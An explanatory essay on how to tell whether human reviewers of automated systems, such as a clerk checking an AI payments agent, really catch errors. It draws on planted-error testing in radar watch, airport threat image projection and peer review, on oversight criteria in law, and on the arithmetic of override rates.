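Green draws on findings like these to criticize 41 laws, policies and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that they all assume people can do this oversight, which most of the research suggests they do badly. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but such a restriction is easy to get around by adding a person who approves everything. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, which doesn't help if officials use it to reject good advice and accept bad advice. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement but include no way to tell whether a review is meaningful.

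His second objection is that oversight rules let an agency adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend, because a person has the final word. Green cites the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin, which accepted the use of risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges remained free to decide how much weight to give them. When the tool fails, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved its output. The rules then make the public less safe, because they reassure people without fixing the algorithm.

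This argument is not a case for more overrides. Green says that American judges regularly depart from risk scores, usually to detain people the tool would release, and he considers most of these overrides harmful. He would find the directors' order to stop 5 per cent of payments no more reassuring than the clerk's 1 per cent.

The argument supports the claim that people cannot do this reliably better than it supports the claim that the review protects nobody. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors, but counters with a study in which algorithmic errors made experts' judgments worse. Both findings can be true, because unreliable reviewers still catch some errors. The clerk did poorly, missing 60 per cent of the wrong payments, but she stopped 80 that would otherwise have gone out.

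Whether the clerk does more good than harm depends on what the company would have done without her. If it would have bought the agent anyway, the 80 stopped payments are a gain. If the directors bought an agent that makes 200 mistakes a quarter only because a clerk would be checking it, then her presence helped to cause the 120 wrong payments that got through. The same question applies to VioGén and the Polish tool, and we can't answer it from an override rate. Green proposes that before an agency adopts a tool, it should have to justify the tool in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public should be able to review and approve the justification. For the company, that would mean finding out how many errors the clerk catches before relying on her.

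## The case for testing reviewers with planted errors

To find out how many errors the clerk catches, the company needs some errors that it already knows about. Planting them takes less work than tracing all 10,000 payments to find them, which would mean the auditors doing her job again. If the auditors plant 50 false invoices over the quarter and she stops 20, her detection rate on the planted errors is 40 per cent.

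That score would also distinguish the two clerks whose logs looked identical. The clerk who caught 80 of 200 errors would stop about 20 of the 50 planted invoices, and the clerk who caught 80 of 80 would stop all 50.

The company can then estimate the errors that nobody has seen. Suppose the clerk is as likely to catch a real error as a planted one. The number of real errors she stopped is then her detection rate multiplied by the number of real errors in the queue, so:

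real errors in the queue ≈ real errors she stopped ÷ share of planted errors she stopped

Someone can fairly quickly check the 100 payments she stopped, and will find that 80 were wrong. Dividing 80 by 0.4, the share of planted invoices she stopped, gives 200 errors, so about 120 got through and the agent's error rate is about 2 per cent. If she had stopped all 50 planted invoices, the same division would give 80 errors and none missed. The company needs only 50 false invoices and 100 checks to get an independent error rate. The estimate is rough with so few planted invoices. It is also too low if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, because the clerk's score would then overstate the share of real errors she catches.

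### Radar operators and factory inspectors

Psychologists first planted cases to keep people alert, and only later to measure their performance. The problem of lapsing attention came to light in the Second World War, when British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips of German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research on watching for rare events, the airmen were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He built a simulated radar display, known as the Clock Test, on which a watcher had to notice an occasional irregular movement. Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

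Many later experiments found the same decline, often because watchers had become more reluctant to report a signal rather than because their eyesight or alertness had worsened. Someone who has seen nothing for an hour comes to expect nothing, and needs stronger evidence before reporting a signal. The tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare is now called the *prevalence effect*, and it suggests making signals more frequent. An instructor could do this for the airmen searching for submarines in the Bay of Biscay by adding false blips to their screens.

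Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, reviewed the experiments that added artificial signals to such tasks. In 1964 Wilkinson had people listen to a series of tones for an hour and pick out those of a slightly different length. They detected more of the real signals when he added 40 artificial ones identical to them and told the listeners how they had done. In her own experiment, which used a visual task, Reece kept the frequency of real signals constant and raised the frequency of artificial ones as the session went on, and the usual decline in performance disappeared.

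Other results were less encouraging. Budin found in 1965 that a few artificial signals steadied performance but a large number made the decline worse. Baker and O'Hanlon (1968) found no significant difference in average performance, though they used an unusual artificial signal, a second display next to the main one. Wilkinson's listeners also reported more signals that were not there. The clerk may likewise start stopping good invoices if she knows that some are false, so the company would have to track her false override rate as well as her detection rate.

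In 1964 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent wrote that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar operators and industrial inspectors more efficient. This also measures how well an inspector detects signals, because the person who planted them knows when each one appeared and can count how many the inspector reported.

### How threat image projection works

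Airport screening is an extreme case of the radar operator's problem, since a screener may work for years without meeting a bomb. In 1990 Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airport security in the United States, to improve the human side of screening. One of the FAA's measures was threat image projection. Fobes and McAnulty (1995), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Screener Proficiency Evaluation and Reporting System (SPEARS)*, expected it to teach screeners what threats look like on an X-ray and to make them pay closer attention, because they would be expecting to see one. Screeners already found most weapons, so the FAA concentrated on home-made bombs, which screeners found less often.

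Threat image projection software stores X-ray images of guns, knives, bombs and other threats. After a varying number of bags, it picks one at random and shows it to the screener without warning. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes two versions.

In cabin baggage screening, the software projects a *fictional threat item*, such as a gun, at a random position in the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. In hold baggage screening, the software can show a *combined threat image*, an X-ray of a whole bag that does not exist, with or without a bomb inside. This works because hold screeners often sit in a room away from the passengers, whereas a cabin screener would notice at once that there was no such bag on the belt.

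The screener then has a fixed time to respond. The software records a hit if she reports the threat in time and a miss if she doesn't, and she sees the result in a message. She gets a different message if she reports a threat when the software had projected nothing. In cabin screening this is called a *non-TIP alarm*, and it means that whatever she saw is in the passenger's bag.

The third message matters for safety because a screener who has seen hundreds of false guns could easily mistake a real one for another test. Once she knows the image was not a test, she follows the normal procedure. Under the American procedure of 1995, a screener who saw an obvious weapon stopped the belt, pressed an emergency button and called the supervisor, and a police officer came to deal with the bag. If she was unsure, a colleague searched the bag by hand.

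The resulting log is better than the clerk's but still incomplete. In cabin screening it records hits, misses and non-TIP alarms. Finding a real knife and mistaking a hairbrush for a knife both count as non-TIP alarms, so the log doesn't separate real finds from false alarms. It also leaves out the harmless bags that the screener correctly let through, so calculating a false alarm rate requires estimating the number of bags from the average rate of insertion. Hofer and Schwaninger suggest recording real finds separately, adding them to the hits and subtracting them from the non-TIP alarms. Some hold baggage systems avoid the problem by projecting harmless bags as well as dangerous ones, which gives a true count of false alarms.

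### The FAA's trials and the operators' passwords

In 1996 the FAA planned a trial of TIP on the CTX 5000, a machine that scanned checked bags and raised an alarm when it detected a possible explosive. An operator then looked at the images and either cleared the bag or declared it suspect. Much like the clerk, the operator decided whether to accept a computer's recommendation, but here the recommendation was to stop the bag, and the operator's usual task was to overrule it.

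*Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000* (Cormier and Fobes, 1996) describes a planned pilot with four operators at San Francisco. The pilot would insert about one false bag for every 75 real ones, at intervals of 50 to 100 bags. Four in five false bags would contain a bomb, and the rest would be harmless bags that set off the alarm. For every alarm, the machine would log the operator, the bag, whether it was a planted threat or a planted false alarm, the type of alarm, the decision, and the times at which the image appeared and the operator decided.

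The main trial, with 10 to 15 newly trained operators at San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila, would begin and end with a separate test of 30 alarms, half of them genuine threats. In between, each operator would see at least 50 planted bags. Cormier and Fobes did not trust live results to measure one operator's ability, because supervisors sometimes helped with a decision or overruled it and no two operators saw the same bags, so they wanted the separate test.

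Cormier and Fobes also planned to halve the rate of planted bags later and see whether performance held up. In the fourth week of the pilot's longer phase, operators would look at 16 images, eight of which they had seen in the first week, and say which they remembered. If they recognised the old ones, the library would need to be bigger. The pilot would also check how realistic the images were, which the FAA planned to examine in a laboratory as well, as Monichetti and Snyder (2000) describe in *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*. Cormier and Fobes scheduled their final report for May 1997. Their plan is good evidence of how carefully the FAA thought about testing TIP, but it contains no results, so it cannot show that TIP made anyone better at finding bombs.

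The first years of live use went badly, mainly because of how TIP was managed rather than because of psychology. Stefani (1999) reported on TIP in the CTX 5500, a later machine from the same manufacturer, in *Report on the Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment*, written for the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. The FAA had told airlines to "turn TIP on" and given them almost no other instructions. Some ran it as they saw fit and others ignored it. At two airports, operators had learned supervisors' passwords and used them to switch TIP off or change its settings. On one occasion they raised the rate from one test image in 50 bags to one in three and set the random variation to zero, so they could predict exactly when the next test would come.

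The auditors warned the FAA's manager at that airport, who was supposed to have the password changed. When they went back, the old password still worked and someone had disabled TIP on one of the machines. They found more unauthorised access at two of the five airports they added to the audit that summer. In September the FAA assured them that airline and screening company staff could not access the settings. Two days later the auditors met an airline employee who had access and had already changed the settings.

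The tampering was serious because the FAA had intended to use TIP scores to set performance standards for screening companies. Stefani recommended that the FAA not rely on any of the data until proper controls had been running for some time. Scores from a planted-error test are worthless if the people being tested, or their managers, can control when the test happens.

### Who requires TIP

The FAA continued with TIP, and in 2000 it was bringing the system to the checkpoints where passengers' hand luggage is X-rayed, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000). After the attacks of September 2001, the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over passenger screening. In September 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, found that the TSA was not using TIP. GAO's *Airport Passenger Screening*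 adds that the agency had little other information on how well screeners detected threats. The TSA relied mainly on covert tests by its own investigators, which it regarded as a "snapshot" rather than a measure of performance. It later brought TIP back.

Britain includes TIP in its security regulations for cabin baggage, under the National Aviation Security Programme. QinetiQ, an outside contractor, does much of the work. Its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* explains that the company creates and manages the set of threat items from which others make the images, and checks the quality of the resulting libraries for the Civil Aviation Authority and the Department for Transport. The company also processes the results from British airports and sends the two bodies a monthly analysis, so the regulator sees figures for the whole country and the airports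 are not left to assess their own results alone.

Commission Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, the EU's main regulation on the details of aviation security, sets technical requirements for threat image projection (TIP). It covers fictional threat items and combined threat images, and it forbids any sign to the screener that a test image is about to appear.

Local staff still have some day-to-day control over the tests. On Rapiscan machines, a supervisor or manager can change how often test images appear, how long the screener has to decide, which threat categories come up and which images are in the library. The software also compares screeners by number of bags, hits, misses and alarms on bags with no test image. A manager under pressure to improve those numbers could choose easier images.

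### Scoring one person

An average for the whole airport may be enough for a regulator, but an employer assessing the clerk needs an individual score. Hofer and Schwaninger used hit rates from two groups of screeners to test whether TIP can provide one.

The first group was 333 cabin screeners who saw one test image in every 50 bags for seven months. If hit rates reflected a person's skill, screeners who did well on even-numbered days should also have done well on odd-numbered days. The correlation between the two sets of scores, which would be 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.19 over one month and only 0.33 over seven. The correlation between earlier and later months reached 0.58, but the researchers still thought this was too low for judging individuals.

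The second group was 74 hold screeners who saw one test image in every 30 bags for 16 months. The correlation between their results on odd and even days was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after sixteen. The correlation between their results in the first eight months and the last eight was 0.75.

The same method worked much better on hold baggage, most likely because the cabin images were too easy. Nearly everybody caught nearly all of them, so the small differences between people were mostly luck. The hold images were harder and built systematically. Police experts chose 64 bombs of different types, and the researchers put each into eight bags that X-ray specialists had rated for difficulty. They also kept a copy of each bag without the bomb. In the cabin images, a gun could land in an empty corner or behind a laptop by chance, so two screeners could face very different tests. Later research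 on cabin baggage found that TIP gave reliable scores if the images were challenging and each screener had seen about 100 of them.

Hit rates have another weakness, which is that a screener can raise hers by sounding the alarm more often. Among the cabin screeners, non-TIP alarm rates ranged from nothing to 19 per cent. Psychologists deal with this by combining the hit rate with the false alarm rate in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d prime"):

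d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 2 per cent becomes about −2. The clerk's hit rate is her detection rate, and her false alarm rate is her false override rate. She catches 40 per cent of the wrong payments and stops 0.2 per cent of the good ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. A colleague who catches 80 per cent but also stops 5 per cent of the good payments would have a d′ of about 2.5. She is no better than the clerk at telling wrong payments from good ones, and catches more only because her threshold for suspicion is lower. The company would have to decide whether catching another 80 wrong payments is worth holding up about 470 more good ones.

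### Errors planted in manuscripts and research proposals

Medical journals have tested their reviewers in a similar way. Before deciding whether to publish a paper, a journal asks outside experts to read it, and their reports accumulate in its files like the approvals in the clerk's log. The reports are full of comments and criticism that make rubber-stamping seem unlikely, but the editors cannot tell from a report what the reviewer missed.

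*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), a trial by Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues, tested whether reviewers did better when they did not know who had written a paper, or when they had to sign their reports. The researchers added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers in five groups. Hiding the authors' names made no difference to the quality of the reviews. Half of the 221 reviewers who replied found two or fewer of the eight weaknesses.

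Schroter and colleagues published a second BMJ trial in 2008. About 600 reviewers received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. Some had training between the first and second papers, either in person or from a self-teaching package. The researchers told everyone that the papers were part of a study, so the reviewers had more reason than the clerk to expect errors.

In 2009 the GAO revealed that it had given a harsher test to three ethics boards, the committees that must approve research on human subjects. Its investigators had invented a company, a surgical gel and a study with serious design risks in which surgeons would use the gel on patients, and had sent the proposal to the boards.

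| Test | Errors planted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* | 8 weaknesses in one paper | Median of 2; nobody found more than 5; 16% found none |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major errors in each of three papers | Averages of 2.6, 2.7 and 3.0 |
| The GAO's ethics-board test | One dangerous study, sent to three boards | Two boards rejected it; one approved it |

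The journal trials best demonstrate that planted errors can reveal what the ordinary record can't. These reviewers were experts who had agreed to look for faults, and they reported about a quarter to a third of the serious ones. The figures have two weaknesses. Nearly half the people in Godlee's trial never replied, and those who did may have been more or less careful than the rest. A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw may also see no point in listing the others, so reviewers may have noticed some of the "missed" errors and left them out. The Polish advisers who approved profiles they thought wrong show that silence doesn't always mean inattention. The distinction matters less to an editor, because an error that a reviewer doesn't report doesn't get corrected.

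The ethics-board test sent one proposal to each of three boards, so it can't establish a detection rate for any of them, and three boards are too few to generalize from. It resembles the covert tests that the TSA called snapshots. But a single failure can still be informative if the planted case is bad enough, and no careful board should have approved this study even once.

### A planted-error programme for the payments

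The company could run its own version with fairly modest effort. Reviewing 50 false invoices a quarter, at three minutes each, would take the clerk two and a half hours. Most of the work would be writing good errors and making sure none of them costs money.

Internal auditors or an outside firm should write the planted errors, because the clerk's manager and the company that sold the agent both have an interest in a good score. The auditors should base them on errors the agent has made. The 80 wrong payments that the clerk stopped are the easiest to collect, but using only those would test her on the kinds of error she already catches. The auditors also need to trace a random sample of the payments she approved and copy any errors they find.

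The planted errors should include duplicates, wrong amounts, changed bank accounts and goods that never arrived, each in easy and difficult versions. A second auditor should work through every one using only what the clerk can see on her screen. If the fault doesn't show up in the invoice, the order or the delivery note, the clerk can't fairly be blamed for missing it. The auditors should also drop cases that everybody catches, because these reveal little, as the cabin screeners' scores showed.

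**How the errors enter the queue.** Auditors can plant errors in two ways, which correspond to the airports' two kinds of image. They can alter a real proposal, for example by changing the bank account, much as airports project a gun into the image of a real passenger's bag. The invoice then looks familiar, but a real supplier is waiting for the money, so the true version has to return to the queue afterwards. Or they can invent the whole invoice, like a combined threat image. Nobody is then waiting to be paid, but the clerk may grow suspicious of a supplier she has never heard of. It would be sensible to use both methods.

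In either case, the auditors should plant the error after the agent finishes. If they fed false invoices to the agent, it would catch some of them, and the clerk would see only the rest. That would be a useful but separate test of the agent.

Planting 50 errors in 10,000 cases is a rate of one in 200, much lower than the one in 30 to one in 100 common at airports. Planting one in 50 would give 200 cases a quarter and a more precise score, but the agent makes only 200 errors a quarter itself, so the clerk would face twice as many errors as before. This might make her more watchful, which would be welcome, but her score would then no longer describe how she worked before the programme or how she would work if it stopped. At one in 200, the planted cases increase the number of errors by only 25%. The company could start there, raise the rate for one quarter and see whether her detection rate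 changes.

The gaps between cases should vary at random, and nobody in the accounts department should be able to see or change the schedule. The American airports showed why this is necessary. The clerk should know that the programme exists, as screeners do. The auditors should retire each case after use, because an invoice with a name and a number is probably easier to remember than an X-ray of a suitcase.

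**How each error is withdrawn.** The false invoice must never become a payment, whatever the clerk decides. The sequence could go like this:

1. Before planting an invoice, the auditors enter its number and its fault in a register that the accounts department cannot open.
2. When the clerk gives her verdict, the software checks the register before it creates any instruction to the bank.
3. If the invoice is on the register, the software cancels it and records her verdict, her reason, the time she took and the version she saw.
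4. She gets a message at once telling her that it was a test and whether she caught it. If she stops an invoice that is not on the register, a different message tells her that it is real, so that she goes on to call the supplier.
5. At the end of the day an auditor compares the register with the bank file and confirms that no planted invoice is in it.

As a second barrier, any new bank account on a false invoice should belong to the company, so that a failure at step 3 would only move money between the company's own accounts. A good clerk would telephone the supplier about a changed bank account before deciding, so the software should let her log the query and count it as a catch.

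The company also has to remove planted cases from the records it uses for other purposes. If the clerk stopped 20 of the 50 false invoices and nobody removed them, her log would show 120 overrides in 10,050 cases. Her override rate would rise from 1 per cent to about 1.2 per cent, even though she treated real payments the same way. The false invoices could also distort the supplier's account history or, if the agent learns from the clerk's corrections, train it on faults that the auditors invented.

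## The case for judging review by its working conditions

Auditors can plant a false invoice because people agree on what makes one false, such as goods that never arrived or a bank account that belongs to somebody else. But to plant a wrongly rejected candidate among the red scores, somebody would first have to decide that she deserved an interview, and two experienced managers might well disagree about that. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that fairness raises the same problem, because it has several definitions and no decision can satisfy all of them at once. An employer could still plant gross mistakes, such as a red score that belongs to another applicant, but catching those shows little about how a manager handles close calls.

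Scoring also takes a lot of extra work when a reviewer makes few decisions. Airport screeners needed to see about 100 test images before their scores became reliable. If hiring is similar to baggage screening, a firm that fills four posts a year from 200 applications would have to add 100 fictional candidates to score its one hiring manager.

A score is also an average, but the person affected by a decision cares about her own case. If a benefits officer catches 95 per cent of planted errors, a woman whose claim he refused still doesn't know whether he read her file. Nor does a score show why a reviewer misses errors. The company now knows that its clerk catches 40 per cent of false invoices, but not whether she lacks the time, the documents or the will to catch more. It could have looked into all three before it switched the agent on.

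People who find these arguments persuasive would judge a review by whether the reviewer was in a position to disagree and whether she considered the case.

### The four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give a careful account of what being in a position to disagree involves. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

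*Causal power* means that the reviewer can change the outcome. An observer who cannot intervene lacks it, and so does someone with only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The clerk would have only a pseudo-option if a night shift released every payment she had stopped.

*Epistemic access* means that the reviewer knows enough about the situation to act well: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what would happen if she intervened. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but if her screen shows the supplier and the amount without the delivery note, she can't know whether the goods arrived.

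*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any option open to her and carry it through, which includes keeping her mind on the work. She may lack it through no fault of her own if she is exhausted, or if her job is so dull that a normal person's attention would wander.

*Fitting intentions* means the reviewer wants to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. A milder case is a clerk who earns a bonus for every invoice she clears.

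According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, though they warn against treating this as a legal test. In the case of the payment to the fraudster, if the clerk had no time to check the invoice or no way to see that the account was new, then on their view she was not responsible for missing the fraud, and her employer can't present her as a safeguard either.

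Working conditions help explain why review fails. A third of the Polish advisers usually or always approved profiles they thought were wrong, and the recruiters in the British findings had the authority to act but barely looked at the red scores. Planted errors would have given both groups a low detection rate, without showing that the advisers already knew enough and needed the freedom to act on it, while the recruiters needed to look.

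Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder an overseer, such as training, exhaustion and time pressure, and match them to the conditions. Fourteen affect epistemic access, so an overseer's knowledge of the case seems to be the easiest to improve or ruin. The matching rests on argument rather than experiment, and they say that parts of it need considerable empirical research.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on workshops and job-satisfaction research. It links the same four conditions to a role that feels meaningful, mastery of the task, autonomy and stimulating work. It concedes that good design may not stop people with bad intentions.

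The account's main weakness is that it has no threshold. The overseer needs "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, and Sterz and colleagues leave these words vague on purpose because jobs differ in what they demand. They say that how much is enough is an important question, but they leave it open. Two inspectors could visit the accounts department, agree on every fact about the clerk's day, and still disagree about whether her review is effective.

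### What the law asks of a reviewer

UK law generally restricted solely automated decisions with significant effects until 5 February 2026. Since then, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*, it has allowed them subject to safeguards, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations therefore still need to know which of their decisions are solely automated, which by law depends on whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in taking them.

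In its draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator gives five criteria. The person involved should:

- assess the decision at a point where doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
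- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These conditions overlap heavily with causal power and epistemic access. None of them deals directly with intentions, although in 2019 the regulator wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for an override, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). According to the same post, the regulator also asked organisations to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with the system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. A high rate of agreement was a reason to ask reviewers for evidence of their work, but was not enough on its own to flag them.

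The ICO expects the reviewer to apply the criteria every time she makes a decision about a person. It rejects ad hoc spot checks because unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The review also has to come before the decision takes effect. Neither designing the system nor merely entering the data counts as involvement. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* describes a similar position on advertising, where the regulator wants more than a look at a campaign's results afterwards.

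The ICO rejects spot checks because organisations that rely on them review a few decisions and let the rest through. People who favour judging review by its working conditions might cite this as an argument against planted errors, which also cover only a sample of cases. But a company that plants 50 false invoices still has its clerk review all 10,000 real ones.

A harder problem is that the draft requires little proof. The ICO asks organisations to record how the person took part, and gives the example of a manager who warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from a clocking-in system. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, but the example does not mention how thoroughly the manager reviewed the data or whether she asked if the clock was right.

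The criteria could still change. The ICO's consultation ran from 31 March to 29 May 2026, and its list of guidance in development gives "Winter 2026" for the final version. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also concentrates on what the overseer can do. Its list of abilities, from understanding the system to stopping it, applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues find causal power, epistemic access and self-control in this list, but little that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also note that it covers understanding the system's output but omits its input, which for the clerk would be the invoice. The Article does mention results, since people must be able to oversee the system "effectively" and the aim is to prevent or minimise risks,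 so a court could ask for more than good conditions. No court will do so soon, because an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### Checklists or tests

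Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check whether organisations comply. In one, an auditor works through a checklist, asking for example whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer has had adequate training, and whether anyone has told her about automation bias. This is cheap enough for a small company. But the auditor could answer yes to every item and certify the review even if the overseer catches no errors.

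The alternative is to watch overseers at work for a set period and count how often they detect bad outputs, step in when they should and override correctly. This gives direct evidence of effectiveness, but it requires people who know how to run and interpret such studies, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. Nobody has settled how often to repeat the test, for example after a software update or a change of staff.

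Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by testing wherever the checklist gives an unclear result. This would miss the worst case, a rubber-stamping office with a stop button, a training certificate and a signed memo on automation bias, because the office would clearly pass the checklist and nobody would test it. Testing a random sample of the offices that pass would be safer.

The objection that testing takes too much staff time is also weaker for some work than for others. Checking the planted invoices would take the clerk two and a half hours a quarter, and auditors would also have to write them. Testing is practical for routine decisions made in large numbers on facts that an auditor can trace, and a checklist is a poor substitute for it there. For the firm that fills four posts a year, a checklist may be all that anyone can reasonably ask for. Both methods are harder to apply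 when there is no agreed right answer. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if the organisation can justify it after the fact.

Two of these three researchers, Langer and Baum, also helped to write the four conditions, and they do not treat good conditions as a substitute for results. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which they co-wrote, lists available time, resources and clear responsibilities among the things that make oversight work, but it assesses effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. It also warns of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means.

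The BMJ trials show why results matter. The journal's reviewers were free to recommend whatever they liked, and most would probably have passed a checklist based on the four conditions, yet they reported only a minority of the planted errors.

### Evidence that a reviewer weighed the case

Good working conditions show that a reviewer could have weighed a case. Organisations use traces of her work to show that she did weigh it, but each of these traces can be faked.

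**Caseload** is the simplest condition to assess, and the clerk can't easily manipulate it. Suppose a proper check of an invoice takes six minutes. If she receives 160 invoices in an eight-hour day, she has time to check only 80 properly, even without a break, so caseload alone shows that at least half the payments go out without a proper check. A light caseload is much weaker evidence of proper review, because she may spend the spare time on something else. The employer can also make the caseload look lighter by dividing the invoices among colleagues who approve payments in name only.

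**Time per case** can expose a reviewer who approves in seconds, but if a manager sets a two-minute minimum, many approvals will take two minutes, some of them from reviewers who wait without reading. The variation in a reviewer's times is more informative than the average. If she spends forty seconds on both a one-line invoice for paper and a six-page invoice for building work, she is probably not reading the second. She could fake the variation too, but she would have to notice which invoices were long.

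A record of which files a clerk opened can show that a check did not happen. If the delivery note was in a separate file that she never opened, she did not compare it with the invoice. Opening the file proves only that she clicked, and a clerk who knows the software counts clicks can open and close every file in a few seconds. The record is also useless as evidence if the screen displays all the documents automatically.

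**Recorded reasons** are better evidence of review when they contain details the reviewer could have learned only from the documents. "Delivery note shows 36 units, invoice 40" is good evidence that someone read them, while "checked and correct" is none. Reviewers who fake reasons usually use stock phrases, and the Polish ministry gave its staff a list of them. A clerk can now ask a language model to read the invoice and write a convincing reason, and the log would not show who read the invoice.

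Requiring reasons can also change reviewers' decisions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after an override may let a doubtful output through if they think they could not explain their objection well. Requiring a reason for every verdict would remove that disincentive to disagree, but reviewers would have to write a great many reasons for agreeing.

A judgment that the reviewer records before seeing the system's proposal is the hardest trace of review to fake without doing some of the work. Sterz and colleagues recommend considering this order because a judge who has seen a high risk score tends to notice the facts that fit it. They report that making people think about a case for a while before they decide seems to partly reduce this effect, though people then like the system less.

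The clerk would read the invoice and enter the amount and bank account she thinks correct before seeing the agent's proposal. The log would then record her opinion before the agent could influence it, which it has not done so far. Suppose her first entry differed from the agent's proposal in 300 cases and she overrode the agent in 100 of them. An auditor could check the other 200 to see whether the agent had been right or she had simply given way. The Polish ministry had no such record of its advisers' silent disagreements.

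She could still cheat by finding the agent's draft in another window, or by copying the figures from the invoice without checking whether the goods had arrived. A recruiter could enter "amber" for every candidate, although anyone who looked at the log would notice. The bigger problem is that entering every invoice herself is most of the job the company bought the agent to do. The company could instead hide the agent's proposal on a random tenth of the invoices, about 16 a day, and have her enter her own figures for those before she sees it.

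## What the numbers can and cannot prove

The company would learn a lot about its clerk by hiding the agent's proposal on some invoices. But most organisations that defend their reviewers have only an override rate as evidence, and how much that rate proves can be calculated.

Every override falls on either a wrong proposal or a correct one. Let *e* be the system error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. A share *e* of the proposals is wrong and the reviewer overrides a share *d* of those, which comes to *e·d* of all her cases. The other 1 − *e* are correct, and she overrides a share *f* of them. Adding the two parts gives the override rate, *R*:

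R = e·d + (1 − e)·f

For the clerk, wrong payments contribute 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8 per cent, and correct ones contribute 0.98 × 0.002, or 0.2 per cent. The company can read only the total, 1 per cent, off its log. Anna and Ben, two more imaginary clerks, have the same total, because each of them stopped 100 payments out of 10,000:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments in the queue | 100 | 1,000 |
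| Wrong payments stopped | 95 | 100 |
| Wrong payments let through | 5 | 900 |
| Good payments stopped | 5 | 0 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Override accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| Detection rate | 95% | 10% |

Ben has the higher override accuracy, so a manager who checked only the stopped payments would prefer him to Anna.

### What a low rate can prove

Good payments stopped by mistake can only add to the override rate, so *R* is always at least *e·d*. Dividing both sides by *e* gives the ceiling that critics of low override rates rely on:

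d ≤ R ÷ e

Ben overrode 1 per cent of the system's decisions when 10 per cent were wrong, so he cannot have caught more than a tenth of the errors, however carefully he says he read the invoices. Anna also overrode 1 per cent, but only 1 per cent were wrong, so she could have caught every error. She could also have caught none, because all 100 payments she stopped could have been good. Once somebody has measured the system's error rate, a low override rate can prove that a reviewer is missing errors, but it can never prove that she is catching them.

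The only thing a low override rate proves in a reviewer's favour is that she seldom blocks correct proposals. A reviewer who overrides 1 per cent of cases cannot be blocking much more than 1 per cent of the correct ones.

The ceiling is also only as reliable as the error rate used to calculate it. Suppose auditors trace a random 300 of the agent's proposals and find six wrong. Their best estimate of the error rate is 2 per cent, which would limit the clerk's detection rate to 50 per cent. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3 per cent, and at 0.9 per cent she could be catching every error. If they trace 1,000 proposals and find 20 wrong, the interval narrows to between 1.3 and 3.1 per cent. Even at 1.3 per cent, she could catch at most 77 per cent of the errors, so the company can say with some confidence that she misses at least a fifth of them.

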